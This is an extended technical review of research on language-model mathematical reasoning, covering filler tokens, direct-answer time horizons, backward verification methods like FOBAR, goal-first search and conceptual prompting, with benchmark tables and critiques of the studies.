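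Gemini 3 Pro gave unusual results. Counting to 100 cut its arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%, but ten copies of the expression raised it to 68.3%, and filler helped it on the competition problems. Greenblatt gives no explanation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), which tested 17 kinds of filler, points to a possible one. Qwen3.5-397B normally answers about nine in ten four-digit multiplications correctly, but its score dropped to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colours. On those runs it abandoned the short answer format and wrote long replies. If Gemini 3 Pro did something similar, its drop is another scoring effect and has little to do with its arithmetic.

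Baherwani and colleagues also tested a count from 1 to 100 as filler on 13 models, using 1,000 arithmetic problems of the same type. Opus 4.5 scored 45.8% without filler and 57.0% with it, nearly matching Greenblatt's figures. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained almost 11 points from the same count that apparently hurt Gemini 3 Pro. None of the seven open-weight models gained on this arithmetic, but DeepSeek V3.2 improved from 70.6% to 77.9% on four-digit multiplication, so filler can help a model on one kind of calculation and not on another.

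### What the extra text could be doing

The gain from filler seems to come from the extra tokens themselves. Because models are sensitive to cues that a question matters, Greenblatt tested whether a long count in the prompt might help by acting as such a cue. Opus 4.5 scored 51.1% with the usual explanation of the filler, 50.4% with no explanation, and 51.1% when the numbers were described as "distractor tokens". When the prompt mentioned filler but contained none, the score was 45.8%, practically the same as for an ordinary direct answer. Counting, rows of dots and meaningless Latin all worked about equally well.

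Repetition may also help in a way that filler can't. The model can attend only to earlier tokens, and word problems usually end with the question, so the model first processes the numbers before it has seen the question. In a second copy, every number comes after the question. This would fit GPT-5.2's results on arithmetic, where ten copies gained eight points and filler gained almost nothing. But it can't fully explain the gains from repetition, because filler works as well as repetition in Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.

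Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute. These positions all go through the same layers, so they allow more parallel work but, unlike written results, do not add sequential steps.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what happens inside two open-weight models at the filler positions. In one task, the models solved systems of equations. A typical problem includes ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asks for 3da − 79, so the model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Filler raised accuracy on these problems from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2. Filler placed before the question gave no gain on any task.

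They then used the logit lens, which converts the numbers inside a middle layer into the token the model would produce if it stopped there. The intermediate values appeared at the filler positions, the early ones in earlier layers and the later ones in later layers. Without filler, the model goes through the values in the same order, but only at the position where it must answer. When it wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore looks more like the ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like a hidden step-by-step solution.

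Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what these positions hold. They took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different middle value, and replaced the model's stored states at the filler positions of one with those of the other. The answer changed in 34.7% of the pairs but became the other problem's answer in only 6.4%. Most of the changed answers were wrong for both problems, so the swap had disrupted the calculation without carrying over the other problem's result. On another task, adding two facts such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the wrong answers showed a pattern in which the model had both numbers at the filler positions but never formed the sum.

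This account doesn't cover every case. In Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. The filler still helped on multiplication without worked examples, so in that setting the model can't have been using those positions to work on the problem. There may be several mechanisms, and which one operates probably depends on the model and the prompt.

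Greenblatt also left open whether the extra text helps with anything except arithmetic. Most of the competition problems include some calculation, so a model that calculates better would score higher even if its reasoning hadn't improved. Results from 2026 make it less likely that the extra text helps only with arithmetic.

### Direct answers measured in minutes

Safety researchers care about direct answers because people can check a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous plans, but not reasoning it doesn't write down. This concern motivated the Think Fast study, which appeared in June 2026 with Greenblatt among its co-authors. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge and several other areas. Prompts and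 output-format restrictions kept the models from writing any reasoning.

Raw accuracy depends on how hard the questions happen to be, so the team converted it into a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model gets right half the time. For some benchmarks they had measured human times, for others they ran small trials, and for the rest Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times from examples. The humans could use a calculator, pencil and paper, which makes the arithmetic itself cheap for them. The team then fitted a curve to each model's results:

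p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · ln t + b)))

Here t is the time a human needs to answer a question, and p(t) is the model's chance of answering it correctly. The values of a and b come from the fit, and a is negative because questions that take humans longer are harder for the model. The chance is one half when a · ln t + b = 0, so the 50% horizon is exp(−b/a).

GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, with a 95% interval from under one minute to about an hour. Across all models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691 days. As a check, Ward and colleagues replaced human time with the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini needed for a correct solution in eight attempts. On that scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days, with a much narrower interval of 341 to 571 days.

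For models that can write out their reasoning, the evaluation group METR earlier found a doubling time of 182 days. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning. METR's tasks were in software, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits Opus 4.5's gap between 45.2% and 90.6%.

### Mathematics without reasoning in 2026

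In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from the same project, added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The mathematics benchmarks include a set of 897 competition problems that is evidently Greenblatt's, slightly trimmed, and GSM1k, a newer set in the style of GSM8K. All of these scores are for direct answers:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
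| GSM1k | 84% | 97% |
| Competition problems | 39% | 77% |

The best models no longer need to write out steps to solve grade-school word problems. In 2022, PaLM 540B solved fewer than one in five GSM8K problems when answering directly.

Evaluating arithmetic expressions is not the main difficulty in answering competition problems directly. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, GPT-5.2 solved 23.2% of the generated expressions directly and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%. On the competition problems, the scores rose only from 27% to 39%, and GPT-5.5 still did worse than Opus 4.5, which gets more than half of the expressions wrong.

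Filler still helps when the arithmetic is already perfect. A count to 500 raised Astra's score on the competition problems by 12.4 points, to about 89.5%. Nine months earlier, Opus 4.5 needed thousands of tokens of written reasoning to reach 90.6% on nearly the same set. Some of Astra's gain could come from calculations that the arithmetic benchmark doesn't cover, such as fractions and roots. Memory doesn't easily explain the gain, because a model that remembers an answer shouldn't need a count to 500 before giving it. Astra's interface reported zero hidden reasoning tokens in every run.

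The comparison with GPT-5.5 isn't quite equal, because only Astra was told that it was in "immediate-recall mode" and had to produce the answer as its first token. The team found that this new instruction helped, so GPT-5.5 might have scored somewhat higher with it too.

Astra's overall time horizon is much less certain. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in the re-test, so the fitted curve of success rate against question length is almost flat. Taken literally, the fit on the short-answer benchmarks gives a horizon of two and a half hours. When the team added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, the horizon dropped to about 19 minutes. Their published range is 8 minutes to an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes.

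One reader commented that nothing in the data supports a score of zero on those tasks. The team replied that Astra fails many short puzzles, such as sudoku, and would surely fail long ones of the same type. That is reasonable for sudoku, but the estimate still depends on how many such benchmarks the team chooses to imagine. With three, starting at four hours, the estimate is 43 minutes.

The estimate for mathematics needs no invented data, since Astra's accuracy on the competition problems alone falls with length. The fit gives a horizon of 15 or 24 minutes, depending on how it treats the uncertainty in human times. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, from mathematics only, is 30 minutes. In December 2025 Opus 4.5, given five copies of each problem, solved about half of the problems that take people three to four minutes. The studies estimated human times in different ways, so the exact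 ratio between their results means little, but an increase of several times in nine months is much faster than a doubling every 373 days.

A 50% horizon is also a lenient measure. In the fit that gives Astra a 50% horizon of 19 minutes, the slope a is −0.55, and the length at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time is a minute and a half.

### Skipping the long reasoning but not the solution

Reasoning models usually write a long exploratory passage in a marked thinking section, with false starts and checks, and then a tidy solution for the user. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) removed only the first part by filling the thinking section in advance with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model still wrote its solution step by step before giving the answer.

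This method, called NoThinking, is therefore closer to a step-by-step prompt than to a direct answer, despite the paper's title. The experiment that limited DeepSeek-R1 to a single token, the letter of its chosen option, is the real counterpart of Greenblatt's.

Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. With about 700 tokens per problem, it scored 51.3% on the 2023 AMC without the thinking section and 28.9% with it. Much of this gap comes from how they enforced the token limit. When the model ran out of tokens, they made it write "Final Answer:" and answer immediately. After 700 tokens, a model that explores first is often still exploring, whereas one that goes straight to the solution may well have finished it.

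With no limit on length, NoThinking fell behind the full reasoning on most of the benchmarks, at least when the model got a single attempt at each problem, though it used between a fifth and a half of the tokens. On a single attempt, the full reasoning was already ahead at around 3,500 tokens. The exception was formal theorem proving, where the model writes a proof that a computer can check, and NoThinking matched the full reasoning with less than a third of the tokens. Ma and colleagues leave the reason open, but it isn't that the problems were easy, since OpenAI's o1 solved only 30% of one of the two sets.

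## Backward reasoning: checking an answer and solving from the goal

Researchers use the term "backward reasoning" for three different tasks. In an inverse problem, the model receives the answer to a question and has to find a number missing from the question. In a backward check, the model tests a candidate answer by hiding a number in the question and trying to recover it from that answer. In goal-first search, the model reasons from the quantity it has to find back to the given facts.

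Results for one task do not carry over to the others. In 2023 the leading models did very badly on inverse problems, but checks built from such problems improved their accuracy.

### Inverse problems

*Fill in the Blank* (Deb, Oza and colleagues, 2023) turned existing word problems into inverse ones. A program skipped the first number in each question and replaced the second with a blank. In one GSM8K problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that price, and a man buys 16 glasses. The inverse version replaces the 60 with a blank and gives the original answer, $64. Eight glasses at full price cost $40, so the other eight cost $24, or $3 each, which is 60% of $5.

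Each model saw eight worked examples with steps, adapted to the new task.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, inverse | MultiArith, original | MultiArith, inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.8% | 38.6% | 97.8% | 54.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.4% | 10.8% | 97.0% | 14.5% |
| PaLM 2 | 60.5% | 15.2% | 95.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.0% | 6.8% | 89.2% | 11.0% |

Harder arithmetic can't explain the drop on MultiArith. In a typical problem, Lana picks 36 tulips and 37 roses, uses 70 flowers and has 3 left over. Recovering the 37 takes one addition and one subtraction, as does solving the original problem.

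Much of the difficulty came from the form of the question. When GPT-3.5 first rewrote each problem, putting x in the blank and stating the known answer as a fact in the story, and then solved for x, its accuracy rose from 10.8% to 36.1% on GSM8K and from 14.5% to 71.7% on MultiArith. A similar rewrite that described the missing quantity in words instead of using x reached only 19.7% and 40.5%. With an x in the text, the model can write an equation straight away. Deb and colleagues report results for the rewritten version only for GPT-3.5, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4's drop it would have removed.

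Some of the remaining failures were unrelated to working backward. Deb and colleagues read 50 problems that their strongest single method got wrong, and in 10 of them the missing number could be worked out from the question alone. In one, a mother dresses three quarters of her octuplets in purple and a blank fraction in blue, so the blank must be one quarter.

More recent tests show a smaller gap. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CogMath*, had one language model hide a key number in each problem and another check that the problem was still solvable. They reported this test separately for the problems that each model had already solved in their original form, and concluded that the models struggle to work back from an answer to a condition. Their scores for whole sets of problems count only those on which a model passed both this test and a second one, which asked it to explain a step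 of the solution, so they are lower bounds for the hidden-number test. GPT-4 passed both on 83.2% of GSM8K problems and DeepSeek-V2.5, from 2024, on 81.7%. Both models solved about 95% of the original problems, so they lost some accuracy, but GPT-4's figure is more than twice the 38.6% that Deb and colleagues measured. The two studies differed in their prompts, in how they chose the number to hide, and perhaps in the version of GPT-4, so this doesn't show that the model improved, but it suggests that the sharp drop measured in 2023 did not reflect a fixed inability.

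On the harder MATH problems, four of the seven models passed both tests more often than they solved the original problem. Gemini 1.5 Flash passed both tests on 65.9% of the problems and solved 61.5%. Knowing the answer to a hard problem helps a lot and may outweigh the difficulty of working backward.

*Constructing Reverse Thinking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) provides the nearest equivalent for reasoning models, a set of 300 problems. A third of them swap known and unknown quantities, a third give an intermediate result and require the conditions behind it, and a third contain a faulty solution to diagnose. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, scored 90.3% on this set and 93.6% on 500 ordinary MATH problems. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 test on a leading model of 2026, but a sharp drop in accuracy on blanked grade-school problems would be surprising because these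 models now solve nearly all grade-school problems without writing any steps.

### Checking candidate answers by hiding a number

A backward check tests an uncertain answer by using it to recover a known number that has been hidden from the problem. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, had a model sample five solutions to each problem. The model then rewrote the question and each distinct answer as a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam". A program replaced the numbers in the problem with X, one at a time, and the model solved for X ten times. The answer that led to the most correct recoveries was selected.

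With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, this method, called Self-Verification, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.8% for a single solution to 65.1%. But majority voting reached 78.0% with the same model, and applying the check to the two answers with the most votes gave only 78.3%. The check added little because it often picked wrong answers. On the 601 problems where the model's five solutions included both the correct answer and at least one wrong one, it picked the correct answer 58.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for a random choice and 53.4% for the model's single most probable solution.

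In *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept the idea, dropped the rewriting, and combined the check with the vote. Their method, FOBAR, has four steps.

1. The model samples M solutions to the question. Each different answer A gets a forward score, which is its share of the votes:

   P_F(A) = (number of solutions ending in A) / M

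2. For each candidate A and each number in the question, a program replaces that number with x and adds a sentence that gives A as the answer and asks for x. The model replies eight times to each of these questions. Z(A) is the number of replies, over all the hidden numbers, that recover the original number exactly.

3. Each candidate gets a backward score, its share of the successful recoveries. Here k is the number of candidates, and ε = 10⁻⁸ prevents a division by zero when no reply succeeds:

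   P_B(A) = (Z(A) + ε) / (Z(A₁) + … + Z(A_k) + kε)

4. The two scores combine into one, and the candidate with the highest value wins:

   P(A) ∝ P_F(A)^α · P_B(A)^(1−α)

With α = 1 this is majority voting, and with α = 0 only the backward check counts. Jiang and colleagues used α = 0.5, which gives the geometric mean. Results changed little over a wide range of α.

One of their examples asks for the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. The numbers are 21, 23 and 25, so the answer is 21. Of 40 sampled solutions, 24 gave 23 as the answer and 16 gave 21, so majority voting picks 23. That is the middle number, which the model gets if it divides 69 by 3 and stops there.

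For the backward check, the sum becomes x. If the smallest number is 21, then x = 21 + 23 + 25 = 69, and all ten sampled replies recovered the original. If the smallest is 23, then x = 23 + 25 + 27 = 75, and all ten replies gave 75. So Z(21) = 10 and Z(23) = 0, and the backward scores are almost exactly 1 for 21 and about 10⁻⁹ for 23. The combined values are

√(0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.63 for 21

√(0.6 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.00002 for 23

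and FOBAR returns 21. An appendix gives the same problem with less decisive backward scores, 0.8 and 0.2. The correct answer still wins there, with 0.62 against 0.38 after scaling the two values to add up to 1.

Voting can correct an error in the backward check. In another problem, Joan finds 15 dimes in her jacket and 4 in her shorts, and the model has to work out how much money she found. The correct answer, 1.9 in dollars, received 70% of the votes, and 190 received the rest. The backward check scored 190 slightly higher, by 0.57 to 0.43, because 190 is the right amount in cents and a model that reads it that way will recover the 4 dimes. The combined score favored 1.9 by 0.57 to 0.43.

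### How much the check adds

Jiang and colleagues compared FOBAR with majority voting and with their own run of Self-Verification, using the same number of sampled solutions for each method. The GSM8K scores below come from prompts with ordinary step-by-step examples.

| Model | One solution | Majority voting | Self-Verification | FOBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 55.8% | 67.9% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
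| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.2% | 81.9% | 74.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4 | 93.4% | 94.8% | 93.7% | 95.4% |

FOBAR solved about 42 more problems than voting with GPT-3.5 and about 8 more with GPT-4, out of 1,319. When the worked examples had longer solutions, its advantage shrank to one point with GPT-3.5 and 0.2 with GPT-4, and it scored 0.4 points below voting with text-davinci-003. Jiang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the gains of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance. With ordinary examples, FOBAR's average advantage over voting across six sets of problems was 2.1 points with text-davinci-003 but only 0.3 with GPT-4.

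Self-Verification did worse than plain voting on GSM8K with all three models, whereas Weng and colleagues had found a tiny gain. This is probably not because Self-Verification ignores the vote counts when choosing between the top two answers, since FOBAR did about as well as voting when it used only the check. With ordinary examples, FOBAR's check alone averaged 86.2% over the six sets for GPT-3.5, against 85.5% for voting.

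The rewriting step is a more likely cause. In one problem about the hobbies of a class of 50 students, the number who like music is twice the number who prefer basketball. The model's rewritten version changed "music" to "video games" in that condition, so a correct answer would fail a check based on it.

Single-solution accuracy also depends heavily on the experimental setup. GPT-3.5 solved 77.2% of GSM8K here and 58.4% in the experiment by Deb and colleagues, though both teams say they used the step-by-step examples of Wei and colleagues. The teams may have used different model versions or sampling settings.

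### Why a hard inverse problem can still make a useful check

Asking a model to recover a hidden number can be a useful check even if models often fail when the answer is right, because the check only has to tell candidates apart. Jiang and colleagues found that models recovered the hidden number about twice as often from a correct candidate as from a wrong one.

Suppose the model succeeds 40% of the time with the correct answer and 20% of the time with a wrong one. A GSM8K question contains about four numbers, so eight replies for each give about 32 attempts per candidate. The model would succeed about 13 times with the correct answer and about 6 times with the wrong one, which is usually enough to separate them. The test is weaker in practice because the attempts are not independent. A model that misreads a sentence will probably misread it in most attempts, and a wrong answer can then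 pass, as in the tank problem, where the model confuses the water drained with the water left.

Working backward is also sometimes easier. Solving the odd-numbers problem forward takes an equation, n + (n + 2) + (n + 4) = 69, while checking a candidate answer takes only a sum. The check also puts an x in the question, which is part of what helped GPT-3.5 with inverse problems.

An inverse problem gives the final answer and leaves a number in the question blank. A proposed number is easier to check by working forward. Deb and colleagues had GPT-3.5 put the number into the blank, solve the ordinary problem and compare the result with the known answer. It accepted 75.9% of correct numbers and rejected 92.6% of wrong ones, although it solved only 58.4% of the ordinary problems unaided. The wrong numbers were two to ten times the correct one, so they were probably easier to reject than a model's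 own mistakes. Still, a forward check helped when Deb and colleagues combined nine sampled answers from three methods. On the inverse GSM8K problems, majority voting reached 58.3% accuracy, and weighting the answers by the check reached 65.3%.

### Calls and hidden numbers

FOBAR requires many model replies. With eight replies for each hidden number, and an average of 3.8 numbers in a GSM8K question, checking one candidate answer takes about 30 replies. Checking three takes about 90, in addition to the ten solutions sampled for the vote. Jiang and colleagues justify the extra replies by showing that voting accuracy levels off as the number of solutions grows. A user can skip the check when all the sampled solutions agree, so the extra replies are needed mainly for disputed questions.

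The check can only choose among the answers it receives, so it can't help when none of them is correct. With GPT-3.5 and the longer worked examples, majority voting failed on 505 problems across the six sets. None of the sampled solutions reached the correct answer on 211 of these, and at least one did on the other 294. FOBAR reduced the failures to 451, a net gain of 54 problems.

Backward checking also needs a number to hide that affects the answer. In an example from Weng and colleagues, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, and the question is how much she earned over the weekend. The Friday hours don't affect the answer, so a model can't recover them from it. FOBAR hides every number in turn, and hiding an irrelevant one mostly wastes calls because it should add few successes for any candidate answer.

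A more serious problem arises when the answer discards information. Dividing 100 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, but so does dividing 9, 16, 23 or infinitely many other numbers by 7. A model that has to recover the 100 from the 2 can only guess. Many competition problems ask for a remainder, a maximum or a count, so the check should work less well on them than on word problems about shopping.

For questions without numbers, a program can hide a word. Jiang and colleagues did this in a task that joins the last letters of several names. Many names share a last letter, so they gave the model two names to choose from. GPT-3.5 scored 82.6% with this method and 81.4% with voting.

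Weng and colleagues also tried a looser check that hides nothing and asks the model to judge whether all the statements are true together. It works on any kind of question, but it generally did worse on arithmetic than hiding numbers. A proof has no final number to work back from, so the model usually criticises its own written solution instead.

### Searching from the goal

Goal-first search is used to find a solution rather than to test one. *Reason from Future* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this with prompts alone, without changing the model. The model alternates between a backward step and a forward step. In the backward step, it names the last calculation that would give the goal, and the quantities needed for that calculation become the new goal. In the forward step, it makes one calculation from the known facts towards the new goal. A stopping check ends the process when the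 model has everything it needs.

In one GSM8K problem about a triathlon, Jon swims for 40 minutes, cycles for 80 and runs for 50. James swims 10% faster, takes 5 minutes longer on the bike and finishes 10 minutes after Jon. The task is to find how long James ran. With a step-by-step prompt, the model subtracted the 10 minutes from Jon's total of 170 instead of adding them, which gave James a total of 160 minutes and a run of 39. With the goal-first method, the model began with "James's run = James's total − swim − bike". It then used the fact that Jon won to calculate James's total as 170 + 10 = 180 minutes, so the run took 180 − 36 − 85 = 59 minutes.

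The tests used two small models and one worked example per prompt. Two of the other methods also break a problem into parts. Least-to-most prompting lists all the sub-problems first, then solves them in order. Cumulative reasoning works forward, building up hints and intermediate results.

| Model | Method | GSM8K | 500 MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Step by step | 75.6% | 32.8% |
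| Llama 3 8B | Least-to-most | 79.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Cumulative reasoning | 77.0% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Reason from Future | 83.8% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Step by step | 87.2% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Cumulative reasoning | 87.7% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reason from Future | 89.5% | 79.8% |

These gains come from prompting alone, but they may not be due to the direction of reasoning. On MATH, cumulative reasoning, which works forward, gave Llama most of the same improvement. The goal-first method also uses several model calls per problem, while a step-by-step prompt uses one, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that.

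The step-by-step baseline may also be low, because Pushkin and colleagues got 90.9% on GSM8K from the same Qwen model with a one-line instruction and no worked example, compared with 89.5% here.

Xu and colleagues also tested a purely backward version, in which the model does all its reasoning back from the goal before it calculates anything. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 69.8%, about six points below its accuracy with the step-by-step prompt. They suggest that the model loses track over several backward steps without new results from forward reasoning. An instruction to "work backward from the goal" is closer to this version than to the alternating one, so it may well lower accuracy.

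The method had a much larger effect on the Game of 24, where a player makes 24 from four numbers using the four basic operations. With 1, 2, 12 and 12, a backward step might propose 12 + 12 = 24 as the last move. The model then has to make 12 from 1, 2 and the other 12, and can ignore moves like 2 + 12 = 14. On 100 fairly hard puzzles, Llama 3 8B solved 89% with the goal-first method while exploring about 10 positions per puzzle, compared with 19% and about 90 positions with cumulative reasoning.

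GPT-4 gained much less from the goal-first method, solving 95% of puzzles against 94% with cumulative reasoning, so knowing the goal seems to help most when a model is poor at choosing promising moves by itself. The gap widened to 89% against 76% when Xu and colleagues added an extra 1 to each puzzle, which leaves every puzzle solvable but creates more useless moves.

This fits the idea that working backward helps when there are many possible moves forward and few ways to reach the goal. School word problems are rarely like that, since they usually contain only a few numbers, most of which are needed.

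Backward reasoning may also help a model notice that a problem has no solution. *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that starts from the goal, lists what it requires, and reports anything the question does not supply. Even strong models can miss such gaps. When Liu and colleagues removed a necessary condition from problems in the *CogMath* tests, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2.5 returned the original answer more often than the weaker Llama 2 13B did. The stronger models may have remembered the original problems, or they may have filled in the gap because they were trained mostly on solvable ones.

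### What training adds

In a September 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues trained models to use a separate backward mode. They had DeepSeek-R1 turn existing problems into backward ones and write solutions that start from the goal, each beginning with a marker. They then fine-tuned four smaller reasoning models on a mixture of forward and backward solutions, starting with easier problems and moving to harder ones.

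The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Part of the reward depended on whether the model opened in the mode that a separately trained classifier judged better for the problem. The rest depended on the answer and its length:

R = cos(πL / 2L_max) if the answer is correct, and −cos(πL / 2L_max) if it is wrong

Here L is the length of the reply and L_max is the longest reply allowed. A short correct reply scores close to 1 and a short wrong one close to −1, so the model learns to write short replies when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong.

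For Qwen3-14B, the largest of the four, the stages gave these results:

| Stage | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME | Backward problems | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96.4% | 93.6% | 66.7% | 90.3% | 5,850 |
| After both fine-tuning stages | 96.4% | 94.0% | 61.7% | 91.7% | 5,099 |
| After reinforcement learning | 97.2% | 94.8% | 66.7% | 93.0% | 4,056 |

The clearest change was in length, which fell by about 31%. Average accuracy across the four columns rose by 1.2 points. Liu and colleagues give 0.5, but their starting average doesn't match their figures. Fine-tuning on backward solutions lowered the AIME score, and reinforcement learning only restored it. The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, gained more, and its average accuracy rose from 64.6% to 71.0%.

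It is hard to say how much of this is due to reasoning backward. The reinforcement learning stage also rewarded short, correct answers of any kind, and Liu and colleagues did not train a comparison model with the same reward but no backward mode. They also did not test the untrained models with the backward instruction they gave DeepSeek-R1, so the effect of the prompt alone on those models is unknown.

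The trained Qwen3-14B started in backward mode on 12% of GSM8K problems, 30% of MATH-500 and 22% of AIME, so it still solved most problems forward. Backward mode should matter most on the 171 problems from these sets that Liu and colleagues judged easier to solve backward. Their percentages for those problems correspond to 153 correct answers before training and 158 after, a gain that could easily be chance.

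In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to check answers to GSM8K problems by preferring correct pass-or-fail verdicts. Its accuracy at solving the problems barely changed, from 83.1% to 83.6%. Training on correct solutions, by contrast, raised it to 86.6%. They tested on only 250 to 350 problems, so even the larger gain is uncertain.

Training on verdicts made the model reject fewer of its correct answers, 4.3% instead of 13.4%. But the share of its wrong answers that it caught also fell, from 67.8% (40 of 59) to 46.3% (19 of 41). The trained model's "fail" verdicts were more likely to be right, but it was more lenient overall.

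## Conceptual prompts: naming the principle, equation or method first

A conceptual prompt either asks the model for the idea behind a solution or supplies it. A model that states the idea itself can only draw on what it learned in training, so any gain must come from using that knowledge better. A supplied idea might also give the model new information.

### Principles and examples from the model itself

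*Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) introduced step-back prompting, which asks the model a more general question first. One example asks what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas if the temperature doubles and the volume grows eightfold. The general question is which physics principle applies, and the answer is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. The pressure therefore falls to 2/8, or a quarter, of its starting value. PaLM-2L, a Google model from 2023, got the problem wrong both when asked directly and when given a step-by-step prompt.

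The researchers tested the method on high-school physics and chemistry questions and averaged the results of five runs. The step-back prompt included one example of a question with its principles.

| Model | Subject | Free-form | "Let's think step by step" | Step-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L | Physics | 66.4% | 65.0% | 73.2% |
| PaLM-2L | Chemistry | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4 | Physics | 69.4% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
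| GPT-4 | Chemistry | 80.9% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | Physics | 51.9% | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Chemistry | 55.7% | 64.1% | 66.7% |

PaLM-2L gained seven or eight points over the step-by-step prompt. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, gained 1.6 points in physics and 0.3 in chemistry, about as much as its scores varied between runs. The step-by-step prompt in the table also had no example, and when one was added, Llama 2 scored 68.1% in chemistry, slightly higher than with step-back prompting.

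*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested analogical prompting, in which the model recalls problems related to the new one and writes them out as worked examples. The model can also write a short tutorial on the main concepts first. Accuracy rose by an average of 4% across all tasks, including GSM8K and MATH.

### Writing the equations first

*Formula-One Prompting* (Nitarach, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, 2026) tested a prompt that asks for equations. Its first part reads "Identify givens and target. Write the key equations." The second part lets the model choose whether to solve them with written steps, with code, by direct calculation or by eliminating options. The model does all this in a single reply and ends by checking its solution.

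Suppose a bank pays 5% annual interest, compounded monthly, on a $1,000 deposit, and the question is what the deposit is worth after two years. The model would list the givens and write A = P(1 + r/12)^(12t). It could then compute 1,000 × (1 + 0.05/12)^24 ≈ $1,104.94 by any method.

The prompt relies on the idea that models' training data contains a great deal of mathematics written this way. Nitarach and colleagues counted phrases and symbols in a curated training collection of 16.7 trillion tokens. Equation language appeared 3.8 times as often as step-by-step language and 121 times as often as code. The count overstates equation language, since a single typesetting command for fractions accounts for about a third of it, and the researchers call the evidence correlational.

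The scores below are averages over five reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B), each given one attempt per problem.

| Benchmark | Problems | Free-form | Step-by-step | Code | Formula-One | Gain over step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceMath (applied finance) | 200 | 30.0% | 43.0% | 52.0% | 56.3% | 13.3 points |
| AICrypto (cryptography proofs) | 18 | 76.0% | 80.3% | 80.2% | 87.5% | 7.2 points |
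| OlympiadBench (competition mathematics and physics) | 1,438 | 49.0% | 55.9% | 42.2% | 57.7% | 1.8 points |
| IMO-Bench (olympiad mathematics) | 460 | 43.0% | 42.0% | 36.2% | 42.8% | 0.8 points |
| Average of the four | | 49.5% | 55.3% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 5.8 points |

The average gain of 5.76 points counts each benchmark equally, so the 18 cryptography problems weigh as much as the 1,438 in OlympiadBench. Weighting by the number of problems lowers the gain to about 2.7 points.

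The largest gain, 13.3 points on FinanceMath, may come partly from the answer format. In the researchers' example, the correct answer is 0.063, and the other prompts led to about 6.25%, the same quantity written as a percentage. The scoring program accepted only numbers within a millionth of the key. All the prompts mention three decimals, but only the Formula-One prompt has a strict rule for the last line. Nitarach and colleagues did not test the step-by-step prompt with that rule, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to the equations. Code also beat written steps on this benchmark, perhaps partly because a program returns a plain decimal.

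On IMO-Bench, Formula-One did slightly worse than giving the model only the problem. Nitarach and colleagues suggest that olympiad problems rarely have a standard equation to write down, which is more likely than their other explanation, that 90.7% of these problems are too hard for every method. That figure can't be right as stated, because GPT-5 solved about two thirds of the 400 final-answer problems with a free-form prompt.

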